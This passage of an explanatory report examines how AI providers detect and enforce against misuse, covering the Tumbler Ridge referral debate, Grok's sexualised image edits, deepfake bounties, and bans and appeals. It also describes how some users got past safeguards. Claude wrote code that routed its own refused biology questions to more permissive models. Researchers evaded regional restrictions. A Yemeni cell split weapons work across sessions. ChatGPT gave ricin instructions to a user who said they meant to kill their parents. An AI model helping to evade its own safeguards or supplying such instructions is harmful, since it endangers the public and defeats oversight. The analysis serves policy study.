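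O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least part of the work seems to have started before the attack. She did not mention a review of accounts that the company had banned under the older rules. A provider that lowers its threshold could also apply the new one to old cases, starting with bans for violence. Whether such a review would have reached this account before the attack depends on when the new criteria took effect.

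### Lawsuits and a bill

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and thirty people who had been at the school followed in September. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province also sued later that month, arguing in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

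That may be true, but nobody can show it. The police would have had to find grounds to act on a report about a teenager's violent messages and stay interested for eight months. When OpenAI asked for the cases to be heard in Canada, it argued that they involve local policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation.

By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all of them. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) describes the company's two main arguments: that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games.

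The comparison with books fits the claim that ChatGPT gave harmful answers better than the claim that the company kept quiet. A publisher doesn't receive its readers' plans or employ staff to read them.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. A therapist also knows a few dozen patients, while OpenAI's staff see a tiny fraction of the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. But reviewers did read Van Rootselaar's messages, and the plaintiffs say two reviewers considered the threat credible. A court could require OpenAI to act on what its staff have already read without requiring them to read more.

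On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for exchanges about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the American Stored Communications Act, which limits the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley called the reference to the privacy law vague and found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. The province itself opposed keeping the logs secret.

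Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the federal government introduced in June 2026, would enact a Digital Safety Act and set up a Digital Safety Commission. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A campaigner told The Canadian Press that the bill's effect would depend on how the details are worked out. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, wanted the bill passed quickly but said it fell short of what the province had asked for.

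The accused gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Florida's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation into the shooting, and the state sued OpenAI in June.

### The case against frequent referral

OpenAI defended its original threshold by arguing that broader alerts to the police could cause unintended harm. Most people who write about violence to a chatbot will never hurt anyone. Sending armed officers to the home of someone in a mental-health crisis can endanger that person, and a novelist or an angry teenager may end up with a police file. People who expect to be reported may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who would have taken its advice to seek help.

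A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of these costs. Let p be the chance that a flagged user will carry out an attack, q the chance that a referral would stop it, H the harm of the attack and C the cost of referring someone harmless. Referral is worthwhile if

p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral and the police would stop one attack in five, the provider should refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 0.05%. At that cut-off, the provider would refer about 2,000 harmless people for every attacker, and the police would investigate about 10,000 for each attack they prevented. If a mistaken referral is ten times as bad as assumed, because frightened users stop asking for help, the cut-off rises to about 0.5%, or 200 harmless people per attacker.

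The numbers are invented, and no reviewer can tell a 0.05% risk from a 0.5% one by reading messages. But the example shows why sensible people disagree, since even those with a strong preference for preventing shootings could choose very different thresholds. q also falls as referrals increase, because a police force that receives thousands of them can't look into each one properly. A provider that refers too many people could therefore make its most serious warnings less useful.

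OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which summarises an OpenAI post. Even if ChatGPT had only 200 million users, that would be about one referral per million users in three months. By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 mandatory reports of child sexual exploitation in the first half of the year.

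The figure of 200 is hard to interpret. The company didn't say what kinds of threat the referrals covered, where the users were or what the police found. It also gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, so the number might have doubled since the attack or hardly changed.

The public evidence is also biased. Van Rootselaar's case is widely known because she went on to kill people, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other users its reviewers debated that summer, decided not to report and never heard of again. The decision not to report her looks careless if there were three such users, and more like bad luck if there were three thousand. OpenAI plans to publish its first community safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. Figures for flagged, reviewed, banned and referred users would help outsiders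 judge its threshold for referring users, especially with a sample of what happened to the people it didn't refer. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them.

OpenAI also has options between banning an account and calling the police. According to the October post, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, the company has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes their teenager's account for violence. It is also restricting practical information about weapons for teenagers who show no sign of violent intent. These measures burden a harmless user much less than a police visit would, so the company can apply them at a lower threshold. The alert to parents would have mattered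 in Van Rootselaar's case only if she had linked her account to a parent's, and a second account opened in secret would probably not have been linked.

### Grok's undressing requests

Individuals acting alone rarely use AI to commit violence, but the harm is grave when they do. They commonly use it to make sexual images of real people, and that harm adds up across unconnected users.

Around the turn of 2026, people on X found that they could reply to a photograph of a woman and tell xAI's Grok chatbot to show her in a bikini or transparent clothes. Grok posted the result in public, often under the woman's own post. The practice spread without a leader, as people saw others doing it and copied them.

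The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 images from some 4.6 million and scaled up the result. The sampling error on the total is about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is proportionally less precise because it rests on roughly a hundred images in the sample.

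The estimate depends much more on the definition than on the sampling. The group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as well as nudity, and an image alone doesn't show whether its subject agreed to it. The New York Times counted only images of women and estimated 1.8 million over nine days. Both counts are very large, and nobody has suggested that one organisation produced the images.

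Regulators reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In January, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X, and the European Commission opened another under the Digital Services Act. xAI first limited the tool on X to paying subscribers and then announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Both changes applied to all users, so xAI didn't need to identify any of them.

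### A marketplace for deepfake requests

Other people pay to have such images made. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) is a study of Civitai, an American site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. Users can post a "bounty", a public request with a reward worth a few dollars in the site's own currency, and others compete to fulfil it.

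The researchers collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. A language model sorted them by theme, and a person checked every bounty it classed as a request for a deepfake, meaning a realistic synthetic image of an identifiable person. The check confirmed 323 deepfake requests, of which 289 targeted women. Actors were by far the largest group of targets.

Of the 323 requests, 24 were openly sexual, but this is probably an undercount. The language model refused to process very explicit pictures, so for those requests the researchers gave it only the title and description. It could easily miss a request that included an explicit picture of an actress but didn't name her. People who answer an innocent-looking request can also supply a sexual image that nobody openly asked for.

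Most bounties overall asked for a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an image model a particular face, style or pose. Anyone who has the add-on can keep making images with it. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models on Civitai, 96% targeting women, with close to 15 million downloads in total. Each model was downloaded more than 400 times on average, so a single upload can matter more than hundreds of individual requests.

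Civitai banned bounties for content depicting real people in August 2024, but requests continued. Both before and after the ban, the site displayed a notice on some deepfake requests that it allowed only non-sexual images of real people. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual deepfake requests but only 58% of the sexual ones, which were the requests that broke this rule.

### Is repeat behaviour a better signal?

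Among users who requested deepfakes, the most active 20% posted about 56% of the requests. The researchers suggest that platforms could study whether request frequency would help them decide which cases to review.

The study doesn't give the number of requesters, but there can't have been more than about 178, because the least active 80% posted about 142 requests and each of them posted at least one. The busiest fifth was therefore at most about 35 people, who posted an average of five or more requests each. A moderator could read all of their requests in an afternoon.

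Repeat behaviour has clear advantages over coordination as a signal of misuse by individuals acting alone. A provider can see it within one account, without matching payment cards or guessing who knows whom. It also suits cases such as a man who commissions deepfakes of six actresses and has no accomplices. Requiring repetition before enforcement protects people who make a single mistake or whom a classifier wrongly flags once.

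But repetition isn't specific to deepfakes. The busiest fifth posted about 53% of ordinary non-sexual requests, a difference of only three percentage points. Frequent users of any service tend to do more of everything on it, including harmless things. A provider would have to count violations rather than requests, which means judging the content of each request first.

Even a perfect ban on the busiest fifth of requesters would leave 44% of the deepfake requests. It would also come late, because people enter that group only after making several requests. The woman in the picture is harmed whether or not the man who ordered it had done so before.

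Repetition might have mattered more in the Tumbler Ridge case, where Van Rootselaar wrote about violence over several days and then came back after a ban. Returning after a ban for planning violence is a much stronger warning sign than asking many questions, and to detect it the provider only has to link two accounts to the same person. O'Leary promised better detection of such users, with priority for the "highest risk offenders".

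### Organisation and total scale

A scale test would catch the Grok images only if the provider counted together everything its tool produced in a category, such as sexual edits of real people. That total is three million images. Counting each user's images separately would show many small offenders and no large one, and a search for organised groups would find almost nothing.

An organisation test would fail here even if the provider applied it perfectly. Suppose that 300,000 people made ten images each, and that a network of fifty linked accounts made 5,000 more. Investigators looking for coordination could find and close the whole network, but that would remove less than 0.2% of the images.

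The total also suggests a different remedy, which is to make the model refuse such edits. Reviewing 300,000 users at fifteen minutes each would take 75,000 hours, whereas a refusal rule applies to all of them. Investigators are useful against people who find ways around the refusal and those who build and share the tools. The scarcity of investigators' time is therefore a weak reason to put organised campaigns ahead of misuse that the provider can stop without investigators.

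A provider that relies on total scale notices misuse only after many people have suffered, unless it tests new features for obvious abuse before release. It also has to categorize content well. If xAI had counted bikini edits as harmless clothing changes, its total for sexual images would have stayed small while complaints rose.

Some harms are few in number even when added together. The 24 openly sexual deepfake requests on Civitai were about 0.5% of all its bounties, and 23 of them targeted women. A site that set priorities by volume would rank them near the bottom, below requests for fictional characters, which made up 30% of bounties.

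## When does severity matter more than scale?

Ranking misuse by volume undervalues rare harms, especially an attack that might happen once or never. Someone who released a dangerous virus might have broken a provider's rules only a few times. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore judge biological and chemical risks largely by how bad one successful attack would be and who could carry it out.

### A small chance of a very large harm

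Expected harm, or probability times severity, can rank one unlikely disaster ahead of several certain deaths. Suppose a network of 200 accounts sells fake medicine and will certainly kill five people if the provider ignores it. On the same day, one user asks for help with a dangerous virus. The provider estimates a one in 10,000 chance that stopping this user will prevent an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people.

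Network: 1 × 5 = 5 expected deaths

Single user: 1/10,000 × 100,000 = 10 expected deaths

The provider should deal with the single user first, although he will almost certainly never hurt anyone. But this depends on the probability that he will, which nobody can measure. If it is one in 20,000, the two cases matter equally, and if it is one in a million, the network matters fifty times as much. Anyone who imagines a bad enough outcome can use this reasoning to put almost any case first, so a provider needs some evidence that the user could do what he is asking about.

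How much harm the model would add also matters. In their example of a safety case, Clymer and colleagues first estimate the harm that would occur if nobody could use the AI assistant, then count only the harm above that level, so someone who would have found the same instructions in a library adds nothing to the total.

Severity also affects when enforcement has to happen. If a scam network defrauds one person a day, a ban after the tenth victim still protects the people it would have defrauded later. If someone releases a contagious disease, a ban after the first victim is too late because the disease can keep spreading without any further action from them.

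### Who gains from the model

Anthropic and OpenAI both define dangerous levels of AI ability partly by who would gain from them. The table gives the levels for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law.

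| Level | Who gains | What the model would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities | Develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred or so specialists who could do it |
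| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Experts | Work slightly faster or more easily |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Experts | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |

A model also reaches OpenAI's third tier if, connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a biological threat without human help.

The novice levels matter in practice because strong safeguards start there. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. In biology and chemistry, High has the same definition as Tier 2, according to the text quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary.

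Anthropic asks for more protection as the possible attackers become stronger. For known weapons, it thinks a developer should be able to argue that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For AI that could do the work of the best research teams, it thinks the argument should also cover users backed by leading states. Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to all of them alone. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs", according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), but the current wording covers any well-resourced team.

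Experts are more dangerous than novices, but they can already make the known weapons, so a chatbot adds little to what they can do. The greater worry is that it will help novices. Fortune (2025) reported that Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company worried less about unknown threats than about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". The invented figures below illustrate this for a known weapon.

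| Who tries | Number | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Expected attacks without AI | Expected attacks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Expert teams | 10 | 2% | 2.2% | 0.2 | 0.22 |

The experts are still about twice as dangerous as the novices, but the AI model adds 0.099 expected attacks through the novices and only 0.02 through the experts. A provider that wants to avoid adding to the danger should therefore concentrate on novices, while an intelligence agency that wants to prevent attacks should watch the experts. For a new kind of weapon, the novices' chances of success might stay close to zero even with AI, in which case the expert teams would matter more to the provider too.

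This reasoning assumes that novices mainly lack information. If they mainly lack practical laboratory skill, a chatbot may not help them much. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that skill is the main barrier. Its main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can do difficult technical work, but it doesn't show how many others failed, and making an explosive is different from growing a virus. RAND also found that three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions, and today's models are much more capable.

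Because the probabilities are so uncertain, both companies act before they have proof. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. It did so for hacking in August 2026, when it said it couldn't rule out "critical" abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic says it can no longer be sure that its newest models wouldn't help a skilled person with dangerous biology. It therefore restricts the use of models such as Claude Fable 5 for a wide range of dual-use research, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons.

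### Biologists on Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five biological cases. It does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds the names of their institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could put them at risk.

In the first case, the blocked grant application on the chikungunya virus led investigators to a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the linked accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' locations. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The operator also changed the software to send biology questions that Claude would refuse to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator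 described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

In this case Anthropic's classifier worked better than the ban. It blocked every exchange connected with the original application, while the ban delayed the operator by a few days. Clymer and colleagues also treat a ban as extra time that an attacker must spend. A few days' delay might discourage a novice working alone, but a platform with dozens of customers can recover from it. Repeated bans are therefore a weak defence against organised users who ask for dangerous help, and the provider has to rely more on refusing their requests.

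In the second case, a researcher outside the United States was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. These viruses kill about half of the people with confirmed infections but don't yet spread efficiently between people, so a version that did would be extremely dangerous. The same research could help spot such a version early if it arose naturally. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, using American servers and an anonymous email address to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions.

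Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are in its weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these models mainly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis, but it can't see whether the researcher also used a competitor's model. The case still shows how a provider can limit the harm from one user without knowing what the user intends.

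Two researchers who worked on toxins met much less resistance. One built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for improving them, with the stated aim of finding new painkillers and antidepressants. The catalogue also included molecules that cause paralysis. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. This could be a sign of concealment, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to be discreet about unpublished work.

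Anthropic's classifier did little to impede either project, which the company says was by design. It built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these were trained scientists working on new compounds that don't spread from person to person. The same reasoning applies to the orthopoxvirus application that arrived through a reseller, which Claude helped write because the research was about weakening the virus. A threshold based on novices therefore leaves a gap for skilled users, and using the same filter to close it would also block people looking for painkillers.

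### Where a scientist works

Since the research could be innocent, Anthropic relied partly on institutional links. The chikungunya application described work at a military research institute, and both toxin projects belonged to state-supported programmes. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme as a historical reason for caution. The programme aimed to make biological weapons and employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist can therefore be honest about their intentions and still help a weapons programme.

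The drawback is that nothing such a scientist says can clear them. Institutional links are also weak evidence on their own. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An affiliation is more useful as evidence when the work itself is also worrying, as in the chikungunya case.

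Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service, so it didn't have to decide whether the toxin research was dangerous. The bans therefore don't show what the company would do about the same work in a country it does serve.

### Weapons work in ordinary pieces

Rules on conventional weapons are difficult to enforce because a dangerous project can consist mostly of harmless-looking requests. Anthropic describes six such cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

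In the Yemeni case, a cell in the north of the country was working on three weapons, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Its members used Claude Code in place of human software engineers and gave several copies of Claude different jobs, such as doing research, writing code and checking it. They hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed its whole purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests.

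The cell test-fired the guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. But the cell had already built simulation tools that run without Claude, so it could keep using some of the help it had received.

The procurement case in Russia looked even more ordinary. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price enquiries, lists of suppliers and tender documents. The goods had both civilian and military uses, and the emails to suppliers disguised who would receive them. Anthropic describes the separate requests as "individually mundane", but the manager's briefings to a director explained that the aim was to get around European trade controls.

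In both cases, the seriousness of the work became clear only when investigators read many requests together. A provider that ranks cases by severity therefore still needs its methods for finding coordination, but here it has to connect one user's sessions instead of many users' accounts. Even a group may do its weapons work through one account. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small freelance team in Russia that was developing a swarm of attack drones, but the team had used eight of those accounts only for ordinary freelance work. The team designed the drones to pick targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. Anthropic found no sign that the team was part of the Russian state.

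### Hundreds of questions about poison

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of 25 July 2026, which found that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. The users had no known connection to each other. OpenAI said that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers such cases to the police when it considers the danger credible and real.

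Some of these users were probably curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot, but at least one gave a different reason. In early 2026 a user asked how to make the poison ricin, saying it was to kill their parents, and ChatGPT gave detailed instructions, according to the South Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절*. The user named the victims and the means, two of the three things OpenAI's reviewers looked for in threats of violence. If OpenAI only banned the user, as the Journal's general account suggests, the user still had the instructions and the motive.

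A ban achieves less after a dangerous answer than after an abusive message, because the user can keep the answer. The most important failure was therefore that ChatGPT answered. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI classed GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding troubling answers. Executives also told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would obstruct health researchers. That concern is legitimate but applies much less to someone who has just announced a plan to kill their parents.

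US federal law doesn't require AI companies to report such users, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). A bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. It is unclear whether one user's question about ricin would count as an incident.

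The ricin case also shows a limit of the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, much like the definition in California's SB 53. The murder of two parents falls far below that threshold. A provider that looked only for catastrophic risks would overlook most murders.

Pearl doubts that chatbots have made much difference to violent people so far. He mentions a report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, got advice from a chatbot on modifying motorcycles for jumps, and points out that a good book would probably have helped them as much. The same may be true of advice on many poisons. But unlike a book, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and correct misunderstandings, so the comparison is least reassuring for beginners.

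### Trusted access

After its biological cases, Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access, which limits them to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Most people get a model with strict filters, while approved researchers get some exemptions. In 2024, Anthropic said it planned to judge applicants by their general trustworthiness and how beneficial their work was. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* also describes partnerships with trusted life-science organisations.

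Vetting researchers in advance differs from testing for scale or severity because the provider decides before anyone asks a dangerous question. It reduces the need to guess a stranger's intentions from one conversation, and lets the provider set strict filters for the public without stopping all medical research. The alternative is to withhold more biology from everyone. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, argues for wider restrictions in the New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. He says of the companies that "anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix".

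Trusted access burdens legitimate researchers. Suppose the ordinary filters waste ten minutes of a biologist's time each week, and applying for an exemption takes four hours. The biologist recovers that time after 24 weeks, so applying is worthwhile for someone who uses the model throughout a long project. A student with one question will probably give up or use a less careful company's model. Independent researchers and people at little-known universities may also find it harder to prove they are trustworthy, even if their work is just as good.

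Approved users also lose some privacy, because Anthropic wants to retain some of their data to detect misuse after approval. A company with an unpublished drug design has good reason to object.

Credentials are better evidence of competence than of purpose, which is the hardest problem for trusted access. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context and knew how to plan the experiments. In a country where Anthropic offers Claude, someone with the same background might well pass the check and get the stronger model. A novice who wanted to poison his parents would fail it, so trusted access protects best against the people the novice thresholds describe. For skilled applicants, the provider has to judge the particular project, and probably keep checking it after work begins.

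## How far does enforcement against small actors reach?

Few people will apply for trusted access. Most users who break a provider's rules deal only with automated systems and, if they lose their account, an appeal form. Providers act against far more accounts than their takedown reports describe, and most of those accounts probably belong to small actors. It is much harder to tell how many of the accounts did harm or whether the people behind them stopped.

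### Published cases and total bans

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, five biological cases, six weapons projects and a selection of cases from four other areas. By comparison, Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first six months of 2026, about 63,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026).

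Even a very large published case is a small share of that total. The distillation campaign that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts would make up 0.2% of it, and the 832 hacking accounts that Guru and her colleagues studied less than 0.01%. But published cases get most of the attention. For example, a Pakistani newspaper, The News International, covered OpenAI's bans on the accounts behind the data centre and tariff campaigns in *Openai bans China-linked accounts over fake electricity bill outrage* (2026).

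The total of 11.4 million bans is higher than the number of people banned for doing harm with Claude. Anthropic's help page lists three kinds of reason for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. A student banned for signing up from an unsupported country to practise English therefore adds as much to the total as someone banned for asking for help with a poisoning. Spammers and fraudsters probably account for a large share of the bans too, since each can use a program to open thousands of accounts.

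The total also counts accounts instead of people, so the man in Bangladesh may have added 29 to it. It can also understate how many people lose access, because Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold, which locks out members whose own accounts are in good standing.

If 99% of the bans were for spam, location and similar breaches, 114,000 accounts would have been banned for harmful requests in six months, far more than the takedown reports describe. If the share were 99.99%, the number would be only about 1,100. Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

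### Why did bans rise eightfold?

Anthropic closed 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). It closed 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its August 2025 update, and 1.45 million in the second half, according to its January 2026 update. The total for the first half of 2026 was almost eight times that of the previous half-year, and Anthropic published it without an explanation.

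Anthropic's quarterly revenue also rose roughly eightfold, from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The bans may therefore have kept pace with the company's growth. But revenue is a poor guide to the number of accounts, since a business can spend far more without opening new ones. Bans also fell by more than a third in early 2025, when Anthropic was growing too.

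Anthropic may also have begun to ban people for breaking more kinds of rules. Until August 2025 its updates listed only the usage policy as a ground for enforcement, and the January 2026 update added the terms of service and the rule on supported regions. That update covers the second half of 2025, so the wording changed before the jump, but Anthropic could still have started to enforce those rules much more strictly in 2026.

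There is some evidence that enforcement has reached small actors. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that waves of bans in January and February hit people who had connected Claude to outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Some of them were paying $100 to $200 a month. One customer, who had just renewed for a year, attributed their ban to a small Mac app they had built to track usage. But there are unlikely to be millions of such developers, so they probably explain only a small part of the rise in bans.

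Bulk accounts could more easily explain a rise of this size. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. If an operator replaces each closed account with a new one, stricter enforcement produces more bans even when the number of offenders stays the same, so the total partly measures how often banned operators return.

The next total may be even higher. Anthropic told investors that it expanded its systems for detecting violations in August and September, after the period covered by the count of 11.4 million bans.

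### Appeals and mistaken bans

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3% | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 4% | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3% | 11% |

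In 2026 banned users appealed about as often as before, but Anthropic reversed its decision more than three times as often. Its detection may have become less accurate, perhaps because of a few badly designed sweeps. Its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or more of the people who appealed may have had a good case. The figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic's figures also don't include the share of bans that were mistakes. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes in six months, or 0.4% of all bans. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number is about 1.2 million. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because a spammer with a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal. It could still be too low, because some innocent people give up, reviewers can wrongly reject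 an appeal, and some appeals from June were probably still undecided when Anthropic published the figures. On the other hand, Anthropic may have forgiven a real breach in some of the 42,000 cases.

Figures on Claude account bans and appeals spread widely in China in October. The technology outlet 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) argues that appeals are almost pointless because about nine in ten fail. It assumes that most people who appeal are developers and heavy users who depend on Claude for their work. That may be true, but a heavy user in an unsupported country has still broken Anthropic's rules, and a fair reviewer would reject the appeal. The low success rate could mean that reviewers are unfair or that most of the bans were correct.

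A better test would be for Anthropic to have people review a random sample of bans from scratch, including bans nobody contested. Meta publishes a similar measure for its social networks, the share of its removals that were correct. If reviewers examined 2,000 bans and found 100 mistakes, the error rate would be 5%, give or take about one percentage point. At fifteen minutes per ban, the review would take 500 hours.

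### Child abuse reports

Providers enforce their rules against child sexual abuse material regardless of scale. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Anthropic sent 15,079. In the same six months, governments made about 800 requests to OpenAI for user data on all subjects.

Anthropic identified the material in 12,614 of its reports, about 84%, by hash matching. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet on any list of known files. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child.

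Hash matching takes almost no effort per file, so a provider can use it against lone offenders as well as networks. Grooming is harder to recognise because it consists of ordinary words, and someone may have to read the conversation to be sure. The small number of grooming reports doesn't necessarily mean that grooming is rare. Providers probably reach small actors most reliably when a machine can recognise the offence from one file or request. When it can't, the shortage of investigators again limits enforcement.

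The increase over time is partly due to changes in detection. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half of 2025. Its first two updates mention only hash matching against known material, and the third adds classifiers. The 2026 figure counts reports instead of pieces of content, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figures. OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, but OpenAI also has many more users, so the totals are weak evidence of which service offenders prefer.

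### Three ways round a ban

A banned person can open another account, switch to another provider or run a model on their own computer. OpenAI and Anthropic have published many examples of the first two, but no figures for how often any of the three happens.

The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second ChatGPT account without OpenAI noticing, and the operator of the covert biology platform was back on Claude within days. In its filing to go public, Anthropic warned that some users could return through replacement accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

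The filing also includes an estimate that customers who broke Anthropic's policies or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7–2.3 billion. The figure covers their spending before Anthropic limited or ended their access, so it reflects how long detection took more than how often people returned afterward. Free accounts add nothing to it, and much of the money probably came from large customers.

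The estimate also points to a conflict of interest. Closing a free account costs a provider almost nothing, whereas a large customer that breaks the rules brings in money until it is banned. A provider could therefore be tempted to treat small users more strictly. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic does this, and the company warned investors that tighter enforcement could slow its growth.

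A provider could estimate how many banned people return without catching them all, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose it searches for returning users in two independent ways, by payment card and by writing habits. The first search finds 60 people and the second finds 50, with 20 people on both lists. The second search found a third of the people on the first list, so if it also finds a third of everyone, the total is about 150:

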